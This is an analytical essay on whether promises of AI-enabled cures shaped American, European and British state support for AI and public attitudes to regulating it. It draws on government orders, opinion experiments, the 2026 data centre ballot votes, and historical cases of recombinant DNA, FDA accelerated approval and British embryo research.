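| Document | Medicine | Rivalry and security | Energy | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate statement, January 2025 | None | American leadership, national security | None | Jobs, new industry |
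| Data centre order, July 2025 | None | Technological lead, national security | Something to build, not a reason | Prosperity |
| Genesis order, November 2025 | Biotechnology is one of six fields | Technology race, national security | Energy dominance; nuclear power is one of six fields | Productivity, return on research spending |
| Genesis challenges, July 2026 | 4 of 18 | 4 of 18, on weapons, nuclear materials and biological threats | 1 of 18, on the power grid | 2 of 18, on chips and industrial biology |

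(The other seven challenges cover infrastructure, natural resources and general science. One of them, on predicting how living things behave, could also help medicine.)

All four documents appeal to growth as well as to rivalry or security. Both executive orders refer to American dominance, but neither names China. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* describes the administration's purpose as restoring technological leadership against China, and *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports the same framing. Neither order mentions cancer or any other disease, and medicine appears only as a possible use of biotechnology.

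Medicine became more prominent when health agencies joined. The July 2026 announcement quotes twelve officials, and the only two who mention disease are Robert Kennedy, the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director. Bhattacharya said that patients with cancer and other serious conditions "cannot afford to wait decades" for discoveries. Both men were explaining their agencies' part in a programme that Trump had launched eight months earlier for other reasons.

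The four health challenges mostly combine medical records and other data with the government's computers. They should help researchers find the causes of childhood cancers and new uses for existing drugs. A government counting on AI for cures would probably want to run more clinical trials or speed them up, but none of the four is mainly about doing so.

Counting reasons in this way has limits. The Energy Department is responsible for energy and nuclear weapons, so its programmes will emphasise both. Lawyers tend to give reasons that fall within an agency's legal powers, and they may leave out a hope that influenced the president.

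One order, which Trump signed in September 2025, does rest on the hope that AI can help cure childhood cancer. His administration said it would double the yearly budget of a childhood cancer data programme from $50 million to $100 million. As a rough comparison, the increase is 1 per cent of the $5 billion for Genesis. This is good evidence that the promise of a cure can attract public money, but that it has attracted far less than promises of dominance, security and growth.

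The documents therefore count against the claim that promised cures won American state support for AI, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that the cures make that support easier to defend. Few voters care about data centres for their own sake, so a president who wants to help build them has good reason to ask about cancer in front of reporters.

### Europe and Britain

European leaders have made health more central to their case. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. She said AI would improve health care, research and competitiveness, mentioning health care first. The European Commission gave medicine as an example of a field where the centres could bring breakthroughs.

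By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven gigafactories at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The cost per gigafactory has hardly changed, at a little over €4 billion, so the total has risen mainly because more are planned. The same article reports that von der Leyen was telling EU leaders that Europe needed at least €500 billion to achieve technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, much of it American. EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026) reports that the EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to concentrate on sectors including health, manufacturing and robotics.

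Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The government agreed to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI growth zones", where data centres would get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. It said AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the economy over a decade, and announced £14 billion of private investment. In June 2025 it set aside £2 billion of public money for the plan. That November it added a strategy for AI in science, with up to £137 million in funding and drug discovery as the first priority.

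British ministers' medical claims in January 2025 were also more modest than Altman's or Ellison's. The ministers spoke of diagnosing breast cancer sooner and getting patients home from hospital faster, and said hospitals were already using AI for both. These benefits are easier to check than a cure, and a government that runs most of the country's hospitals will have to answer for it if they do not appear.

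In both places, the largest sums still go to computing power that companies and scientists can use for almost anything. America is China's main rival, but Europe and Britain have made similar investments, citing growth and independence as reasons. Rivalry with China alone therefore probably doesn't explain state support for AI, although European and British leaders are also reacting to American spending.

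### Which support carries safety conditions

Most of the American support described here does not require developers to limit the harm their models could do. Trump's emergency help for Stargate came with no such condition, and the data centre order does not require companies that receive land, loans or faster permits to test their models or report the results.

The Genesis order's security rules require officials to vet outside users, protect data against hackers and enforce the laws on classified information and exports. These rules should keep some dangerous people away from the platform, but they do not require anyone to check whether a model trained on it could help to design a dangerous virus. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that combining large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories could make it easier to design one. When they wrote in December 2025, the government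 had not finished revising its rules for the riskiest biological research.

Europe and Britain mostly keep safety separate from funding. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer advanced models in Europe, whether or not they use a gigafactory. Britain funds an AI Security Institute that tests models, but companies do not have to pass its tests to build in a growth zone. A general law covers companies that never ask for public help, while a condition of funding can be stricter because a company that dislikes it can turn down the money.

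The clearest example of such a condition is in the order on federal land that Biden signed on 14 January 2025, a week before the Stargate launch. According to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a company that wanted to run an advanced AI data centre on a federal site had to meet security standards and report who was paying for it. It also had to sign an agreement to cooperate on research and evaluations with the AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models. This condition was fairly light, since the company did not, on this summary, have to pass a test. Trump revoked the order six months later, while the government was still choosing sites, so nobody learned whether developers would accept safety evaluations in return for land.

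## Do promised benefits change what the public wants?

Promised cures can make state support for AI easier to defend only if voters respond to them, though politicians may act on promises that most voters discount. In experiments, people who read about a technology's benefits tend to like it a little more and become more willing to spend public money on it, but they still want rules almost as much as before.

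### Experiments on nanotechnology

A frame is a choice of which facts to emphasise. *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) tested several frames in a national American survey. The frames changed opinions consistently but only slightly. Specific risks and benefits had more influence than general beliefs about the merits of science. If people respond to AI the same way, a promise to cure cancer should persuade more of them than Altman's promise of faster scientific progress.

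In polls at the time, few Americans claimed to know much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. This seemed to show that promoters could win support just by informing people. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested this idea in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They gave some people balanced information about risks and benefits, gave others none, and compared their views.

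*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, found that information about nanotechnology did not make the experiment's 1,850 subjects more favourable as a group. Their reactions depended on their values. People who favoured free enterprise and established authority tended to become more positive, while people who favoured equality and collective action became more worried. The polls were probably misleading because people who already like technology are more likely to read about it. A companion paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, found that people judged the risks largely by how nanotechnology made them feel.

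### Experiments on AI

Three larger experiments have since tested promises and warnings about AI. The table shows how much each text shifted its readers' views, compared with people who read neither.

| Promised benefit | Support for AI or for spending on it | Demand for rules after the promise | Demand for rules after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better health, work, safety and education | Up 0.24 on a 7-point scale | No significant change | Up 0.21 on a 7-point scale |
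| Higher productivity and new jobs | Up 3.3 percentage points | Down 2.6 percentage points | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Energy savings | Up 15.4 on a 200-point scale | Down 4.2, not statistically significant | Up 5.4 on a 200-point scale |

The experiment in the first row comes closest to testing a medical promise. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news article predicting more accurate diagnosis and personalised treatment, along with more efficient work, safer streets and better schools. Another 877 read a warning about the same subjects, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The favourable article increased support for developing AI but did not reduce support for federal regulation. Because the article combined several promises, the experiment can't show how much the medical one contributed.

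The second row comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician. Among those who read none, 64 per cent wanted the government to intervene on AI and automation. An optimistic statement lowered that to about 61 per cent, and a pessimistic one raised it to about 71. A balanced statement raised it by 4 points, so the warning outweighed the promise when people read both. This matters because voters usually hear both sides in real politics.

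Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign a petition on the subject. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign. Promises may therefore help developers more by discouraging people from speaking out than by changing their minds. But the promised benefit in this experiment was economic growth, and the promise of a cure for a disease might move people more.

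The third row is based on *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), in which 2,142 Americans read short texts about AI and energy. The favourable text, which described how AI could make buildings more efficient, greatly increased support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling. The abstract also reports lower support for regulation, but that change was small enough to be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the effect on support for the subsidy was strong because the text and the subsidy concerned the same thing. By that reasoning, a promised cancer cure should increase support for cancer research more than support for data centres.

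All three experiments measured opinions straight after people read one text, and the effects may fade. Shorter messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), 59 per cent of people who read one hopeful sentence supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read nothing and 55 per cent of those who read a frightening sentence.

AI does not seem to divide people as nanotechnology did in Kahan's experiment. Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement had the most effect on people who started out positive about AI, and the optimistic statement on people who started out negative, so the two groups moved closer together.

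Experiments also bear on Bareis's argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about present problems. They ran three experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. This is good evidence about readers, but Bareis was also writing about politicians and the press, whose attention could still shift. Warnings about extinction may not even be persuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children moved them most and those about extinction least.

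### Expecting cures and wanting rules

Many Americans believe that AI will help medicine and also want the government to regulate it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. In it, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, by far the best result of the seven areas surveyed. Yet 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans. Because these figures add up to 122 per cent, at least 22 per cent of respondents held both views. The overlap would be about 37 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated.

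Optimism about AI in general reduces the demand for rules, but much of it remains. Among people who expected AI's overall effect on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent wanted more regulation, compared with 47 per cent of those who expected a somewhat positive effect and 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive one. The last group had only 84 members, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), so its true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

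The two views are compatible because people can want a product and also want someone to check it, as they do with medicines. Expected benefits still affect how much people like AI. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which people's judgements of AI depended more on how useful they thought it was than on their fears.

Other polls support the finding on regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute favours stronger regulation, but it paired most options with the strongest objection to each, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters, found that those who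 actually vote are more in favour of regulation than those who don't, and politicians have more reason to listen to people who vote.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the choice between safety and innovation more directly, in seven countries. People compared pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in purpose, who wrote them and whether they were national or international. They generally preferred rules meant to protect people over rules meant to encourage innovation, and rules written by governments over those written by technology firms.

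There is less evidence on how fast people want AI to develop. TokenFeed's *AI is eating jobs, voters have other things on their mind* cites an Ipsos poll in which more than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted regulation and slower development. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution*, a memo from a centrist think tank, concludes that voters would give up some speed for safety but do not want to freeze innovation. Neither measures how long a delay to a treatment people would accept in return for a safety rule, which is the question that matters most for promised cures.

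### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict the data centres that AI depends on. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, of which the industry won one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry (2026) counts 47 measures and also finds one industry victory. By his count, 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes favoured restrictions.

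Developers had promised these places benefits of their own. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue, and sets them against voters' worries about water, electricity, land and noise. In private testing, the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, had read voters a statement about local jobs, community funds and better infrastructure. The share who said it made them more supportive of data centres was 28 points higher than the share who said it made them less supportive.

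The method partly explains the contrast with the results. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition counts as more supportive in a message test but still votes no. The test also had no opposing campaign to remind people of their electricity bills.

Voters were most opposed to data centres when asked about them directly or about having them nearby. Lundry calculates that the side favouring restrictions averaged 81 per cent when the ballot simply asked whether people wanted data centres, but 51 per cent on procedural rules that did not mention data centres. He also cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 per cent to 40 on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65 per cent opposed them in their own town.

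The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews of large developments. But this was not a vote for a data centre. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the measure would not have affected the one already planned there.

Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is strong, so these towns are not a random sample. But the NBC exit poll that Lundry quotes found 76 per cent of voters opposed to a data centre in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent after the spring survey, while views on regulating AI hardly changed. If general fear of AI were driving the opposition, support for regulation should have risen too.

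Electricity bills are a better explanation. Lundry reports that in a poll OpenAI paid for, 23 per cent named higher bills as their main worry about data centres and 15 per cent named harm from AI. The votes are therefore strong evidence that promised jobs and tax revenue do not outweigh local costs, but weak evidence about promised cures. A person who expects AI to cure cancer can still vote against a data centre next door, because the cure would reach them wherever it was built.

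State support became an election issue in Texas, where data centres are exempt from sales tax at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, had called for an end to the exemption, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). It is hard to say how many votes this won him. Nationally, only 3 per cent of voters in the OpenAI-funded poll called data centres their most important issue. The pollsters first asked half the sample whether candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote at all, and 33 per cent of that half said yes. When the pollsters skipped that question and asked how much the positions had influenced people's votes, 57 per cent reported some influence.

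### Does hype destroy trust in science?

Scientists and ethicists often warn that the public will stop trusting science if its promises fail. Zubin Master and David Resnik found in *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (2013) that scholars repeated this claim without much evidence. They called for studies that measure hype, trust and public support separately, because people may lose enthusiasm for one technology without losing trust in scientists.

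For the claim to hold, people must hear a promise, believe it, notice that it has failed, blame the scientists and then extend the blame to science in general. Brown describes people with Parkinson's disease who had noticed the failures, but Brown and Michael's interviewees mostly blamed biology when pig-organ transplants failed.

National figures give the claim little support. In the US General Social Survey, about 40 per cent of Americans expressed a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in most years from the 1970s to the late 2010s. Early gene therapy disappointed people during that period, and several of Collins's genome forecasts for 2010 failed. Patients who had followed those promises closely could still have lost trust without noticeably changing the national average.

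Later research on AI points to perceived harm, rather than missing benefits, as a cause of distrust. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) used an American panel from 2023 to 2025 and found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general or climate scientists, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. In the May 2024 experiment, the warning slightly reduced people's faith that science solves more problems than it creates, while the hopeful article had no effect on it. Nobody in that experiment read about a failed promise, so it did not test how people respond to one.

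A missed deadline for curing cancer might do more damage, since the promise is well known and many families would have a reason to remember it. But only people who believed the promise would be disappointed. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were suspicious of government and technology leaders who say AI's economic gains will benefit everyone. If voters are equally suspicious of promised cures, a failure would mostly confirm their existing view of the companies and might not change their trust in other scientists much.

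## Did promised cures soften the oversight of earlier technologies?

Most voters want rules even when they expect cures, but legislators and regulators write them. Their decisions differed in three earlier cases. In the 1970s the US Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none. From 1992 the FDA let some drugs reach patients on weaker evidence. In 1990 the British Parliament allowed research on human embryos, but only under a new regulator with legal powers.

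### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory also planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him that this might carry cancer-causing genes into people, and Berg backed away from that part of the work.

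In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The technique had not harmed anyone, but nobody could estimate the danger. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), research stopped around the world until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

About 150 scientists attended the Asilomar conference. On the last evening, lawyers told them that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on having a say. Fredrickson (1991), who became NIH director soon after the conference, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that only four or five people voted against the final statement the next day. The statement allowed most work to resume, with stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. An NIH committee adopted it as interim rules the day after the vote,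 and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines were a condition of funding. A university that broke them could lose its federal grants, but a drug company that took no federal money could ignore them.

### The bills of 1977

The public remained worried even with the guidelines in place. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments in 1976 while a panel of residents reviewed them, and other towns began writing their own rules. In 1977 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Congress for federal restrictions, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.

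Many researchers wanted a federal law too, because a single national standard would protect them from different rules in every town, but they objected to Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. According to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, it called for an 11-member national commission to set safety standards and license laboratories, with six seats for non-biologists. More than two dozen scientific societies agreed on an alternative that left authority with the health department and gave researchers substantial representation on local safety committees.

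One argument against the Kennedy bill was that it would delay new medicines. In the spring of 1977, scientists had copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria, which suggested that bacteria could soon make human insulin. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the magazine *Reason*, presented mass-produced insulin, and eventually a cure for cancer, as benefits that the Senate's plans could delay. This kind of cost-of-delay argument holds that a safety rule causes deaths if it postpones a life-saving benefit. The argument was fairly weak for insulin, because people with diabetes could already inject insulin from pigs and cattle. They stood to gain a purer and more secure supply, but few would have died waiting for it.

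During the race to produce insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with another carrier, but the NIH learned of the breach only months later, from a journalist. At a hearing that November, Senator Adlai Stevenson III told the researchers that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their peers.

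None of the bills introduced between the 1976 guidelines and the end of 1978 became law. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 of them, while Distillations counts 16.

### Evidence or interests?

Many scientists would say the bills failed because new evidence had lowered the estimated risk. By about the end of 1977, some of those who had called for the moratorium were arguing that hundreds of experiments had harmed nobody. They added that K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not settle in the human gut, and that bacteria sometimes exchange genes with other species in nature. Kennedy cited new evidence when he withdrew support for his bill in September 1977.

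The historian Susan Wright disagrees. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that "the exertion of social interests" settled the matter while the technical problems remained unresolved. She includes the interests of governments, corporations, the new genetic engineering firms and scientists. Her earlier *Molecular Politics* (1994) treats biomedical research as an "affected industry" that lobbied against regulation as other industries do.

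The timing partly supports her argument. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to discuss whether K12 could cause an epidemic. Their chairman sent the NIH a reassuring letter within weeks, but the full proceedings came out only in 1978, so legislators heard the conclusion long before most scientists could check it. The question was also narrow. A finding that K12 would not cause an epidemic is weak evidence about the safety of experiments with other organisms, or about the risk to a laboratory worker who swallows K12.

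Britain offers a rough test of whether evidence alone decided the rules, because its officials had much the same evidence as America's. Britain's advisory group included trade unionists who spoke for laboratory workers, and its policy differed from America's between 1976 and 1978, which suggests that union representation also mattered. After 1978, worries about foreign competition grew and the two countries' policies converged. That convergence could reflect either commercial pressure or the evidence, since reassuring evidence was growing at the same time.

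I think the evidence was real and the interests determined how broadly people applied it. The promise of medicines probably mattered less than either. Berg told Congress that the proposals would "stultify the creativity and initiative" of scientists, which is an argument about freedom. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that New York's governor gave a similar reason when he vetoed a restrictive state bill in 1977, after heavy lobbying by biologists. Spivak and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that the visible promise of insulin may have outweighed ethical concerns. In September 1978, a year after Kennedy gave up his bill, the company Genentech announced that bacteria had made human insulin.

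Oversight continued after the bills failed. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Its committee then took on gene therapy, the field in which a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most, and notes that the technique turned out to pose no unique dangers. That counts in favour of the scientists who resisted a permanent commission, although nobody could have known it in 1977.

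### Approving drugs on early signs

Unlike recombinant DNA, medicines had a powerful regulator, the FDA, long before anyone promised to cure AIDS. In October 1988, ACT UP activists surrounded the agency's headquarters and demanded faster access to promising AIDS drugs. A week later, the agency said it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after Phase II trials, as The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace* recounts. The FDA added accelerated approval in 1992.

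A company that uses this route first runs a trial with a surrogate measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood. The FDA judges whether a change in that measure is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. If so, the company may start selling the drug, but it must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA sets a deadline for that trial, and afterwards either grants full approval or withdraws the approval.

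This puts something like van Lente's promise-requirement cycle into law. The regulator accepts a promise, and the company takes on a duty to deliver. But the company can already sell the drug, so it has less reason to hurry with a trial that could end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor.

The FDA has come to use accelerated approval mainly for cancer. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counts 278 accelerated approvals. In the first decade, 65 per cent were for infectious diseases, mostly HIV, but in the last decade 83 per cent were for cancers.

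The sociologists Courtney Davis and John Abraham argue in *Unhealthy pharmaceutical regulation* that "promissory science" led American and European regulators to accept weaker evidence. They say regulators expected innovative drugs to help patients, and let that expectation make up for gaps in the proof that the drugs did. Their cases include diabetes drugs, cancer drugs and a supposed breakthrough that harmed patients.

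Others have found that the FDA has promoted innovation as well as judged it. In *The ratio of vision to data*, Hogarth and Martin describe how in the mid-2000s the agency became an advocate for genetic tests that would match patients to drugs, one of the expected benefits of the Human Genome Project. This brought it into dispute with other regulatory bodies over how much evidence the tests needed. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) argue that the agency now makes many judgements about innovation, and that this raises serious concerns.

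Some of the change also has a scientific explanation. By the 2010s cancer researchers had better-established surrogate measures and more drugs aimed at particular faults in tumours, so early evidence may have become more informative. Whether it was informative enough depends on what the confirmatory trials found.

### What the confirmatory trials found

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* cites research showing that nearly half of the drug uses that won accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some trials were unfinished because the approvals were recent, but companies also missed deadlines.

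*Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* looked at 87 approved cancer drug uses that were still on the market. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them (22 per cent). The other 68 did not necessarily fail, because some trials were unfinished and others measured something other than survival.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports somewhat better results, partly because it counts trials that companies had completed. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed a significant effect on survival. Only 35 reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant improvement. Of the trials that could be scored on a scale European cancer doctors use to rate benefits, 47 per cent earned a high rating and 23 per cent a low one.

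Even a completed trial may not show whether a drug helps patients. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. For example, if a company shows first that its drug shrinks tumours and then that it delays their growth, patients still may not know whether the drug will help them live longer.

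These figures support Davis and Abraham's claim that regulators accepted less evidence, but they do not show that patients were worse off. A trial can miss a survival gain if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, and some drugs relieve symptoms without extending life.

Either side could cite the lung cancer drug Iressa. The FDA approved it in 2003 after it shrank tumours in about a tenth of patients. A large trial then found no overall gain in survival, and in 2005 the agency restricted it to patients who already seemed to be benefiting. Most people who took the drug did not benefit, and nobody could yet identify the minority who would. By 2015 researchers had learned that it works mainly in tumours with a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for patients with those tumours.

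### The patients' reply

Many patients consider waiting for proof dangerous in itself. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* reports that drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to move from accelerated to full approval. Accelerated approval could therefore give patients an effective drug about two years earlier, and many people with advanced cancer would not have lived through the wait. For drugs whose trials showed no survival benefit, the median was 3.7 years, so patients spent longer taking the less beneficial drugs.

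HIV drugs are the strongest argument for early access. AIDS killed most people who developed it in the early 1990s. The surrogate measures proved to be good predictors of whether the drugs helped patients, and drugs approved this way became part of the combinations that made HIV survivable. The FDA later converted 44 of the 52 accelerated approvals from the first decade into full ones. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2025) credits the programme with early access to more than 300 products and recommends improving its procedures without slowing it down.

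The same loyalty makes it hard to withdraw approval from a failed drug. The FDA approved Avastin for an advanced form of breast cancer in 2008, but later trials found a much smaller effect on tumour growth than the first had, and no gain in survival. When the agency held hearings in June 2011 on withdrawing the approval, scores of protesters tried to enter the building. One man's sign read "My wife is not a statistic", according to Undark's *More and More, New Drugs Clear the FDA With ‘Accelerated Approval’*. The FDA withdrew the approval that November, almost four years after granting it.

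### Aducanumab and the 2022 reform

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, tested how far the FDA would relax its standards. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Biogen later reported that, with more data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo, but high-dose patients in the other trial had not.

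In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, a surrogate measure it had not asked the advisers to vote on. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial.

Three advisers resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. In the trials, about four in ten patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling or small bleeds, mostly without symptoms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

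The Alzheimer's Association had campaigned for approval, and the lack of any treatment that slowed the disease clearly affected the decision. But the FDA's case had some basis. In 2022 a trial found that lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months. The difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, so doctors still argue about whether patients would notice it. Removing amyloid may therefore predict some benefit, but the FDA had little proof of that in 2021.

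Congress responded in December 2022 by tightening the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants such approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug through a quicker procedure. In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Herder argues that one notorious drug should not define the reforms. After studying other accelerated approvals and interviewing senior FDA officials, he concludes that the agency's core priorities need to change. He has a point, because the new powers depend on officials who are willing to use them. Even so, a badly supported promise led Congress to make the programme stricter without closing it.

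### Embryo research in Britain

Opponents of embryo research in Britain had a more basic objection, that the research was wrong even if it worked. After the first birth through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In July 1984 the committee proposed allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing authority with legal powers.

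The first reaction to embryo research was hostile. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned it, and opponents stopped the bill only by using up the time for debate. *The Embryo Research Debate* (Mulkay, 1997), the main study of the episode, describes how the advocates of research eventually won.

Scientists, doctors and patient groups formed a campaign called Progress later in 1985. They said embryo research would improve treatment for infertility, reduce miscarriages and help families avoid passing on inherited diseases. Two medical bodies also set up a voluntary licensing authority, which let researchers show that they could work within limits. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team reported pregnancies in women at risk of having sons with serious inherited disorders. The team had tested the embryos and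 transferred only female ones. MPs then voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

Mulkay (1993), in *Rhetorics of Hope and Fear in the Great Embryo Debate*, finds that in the final parliamentary debate on embryo research, supporters appealed to hope of medical progress and opponents to fear of where the science would lead. The two sides also disagreed about who belongs to the human community, and therefore about what the moral limits of research should be.

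The promised treatments probably helped change the result, because by 1990 MPs had to weigh the science fiction fears of 1984 against real families and a working technique. But other things had also changed: the government supported research, the campaign was well organised, and a general election had replaced many MPs.

Warnock had recommended a regulator before the campaign began, so the promise of cures was not the only reason for creating one. The government's bill let MPs choose only between banning embryo research and allowing it under licence. The campaigners willingly accepted a licensing authority because it was their best answer to people who feared that scientists would go too far. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made unlicensed embryo research a crime.

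This case clearly shows that promised benefits can lead to stricter rules. A promise of treatment won permission for the research, and the permission came with stricter legal oversight than the scientists had worked under before. Opponents could reply that the law made the research acceptable when they had nearly managed to ban it. The arrangement also made later expansion easier. *The politics of cloning* recounts that Parliament amended the Act in 2001 to allow embryo research on stem cells, after a debate that repeated many of the earlier arguments.

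### What separates the three cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Accelerated approval | Embryo research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients named in the promise | People with diabetes, who already had insulin | People dying of AIDS or cancer | Infertile couples and families with inherited disease |
| Who bore the risk | Laboratory workers and neighbours | Mainly the patients | The embryo, in opponents' eyes |
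| Existing regulator | None, but a funder with guidelines | A regulator with legal powers | A voluntary authority |
| Result | No new law; guidelines later relaxed | Earlier approval on weaker evidence | Research allowed under a legal regulator |

A promised cure is more powerful when it would help an identifiable group of patients, but its effect on the rules can vary. AIDS patients and infertile couples were both easy to identify, and both had campaigners who could describe how delay would harm them. AIDS patients helped to loosen a standard, while infertile couples helped to win a licensing law. People with diabetes had less at stake in the fight over recombinant DNA, and scientists did most of the lobbying.

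Who bears the risk matters more. A dying patient who asks for an unproven drug can say that the danger is theirs to accept. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because insurers pay for drugs that fail and later patients lose the evidence that a proper trial would have produced. Supporters of recombinant DNA and embryo research needed a different argument, because neither the residents of Cambridge nor the embryos had agreed to take part. Supporters of recombinant DNA research could point to experiments suggesting that the danger was small. Experiments could not address the belief that destroying an embryo was wrong, so supporters of embryo research offered limits and a licensing authority.

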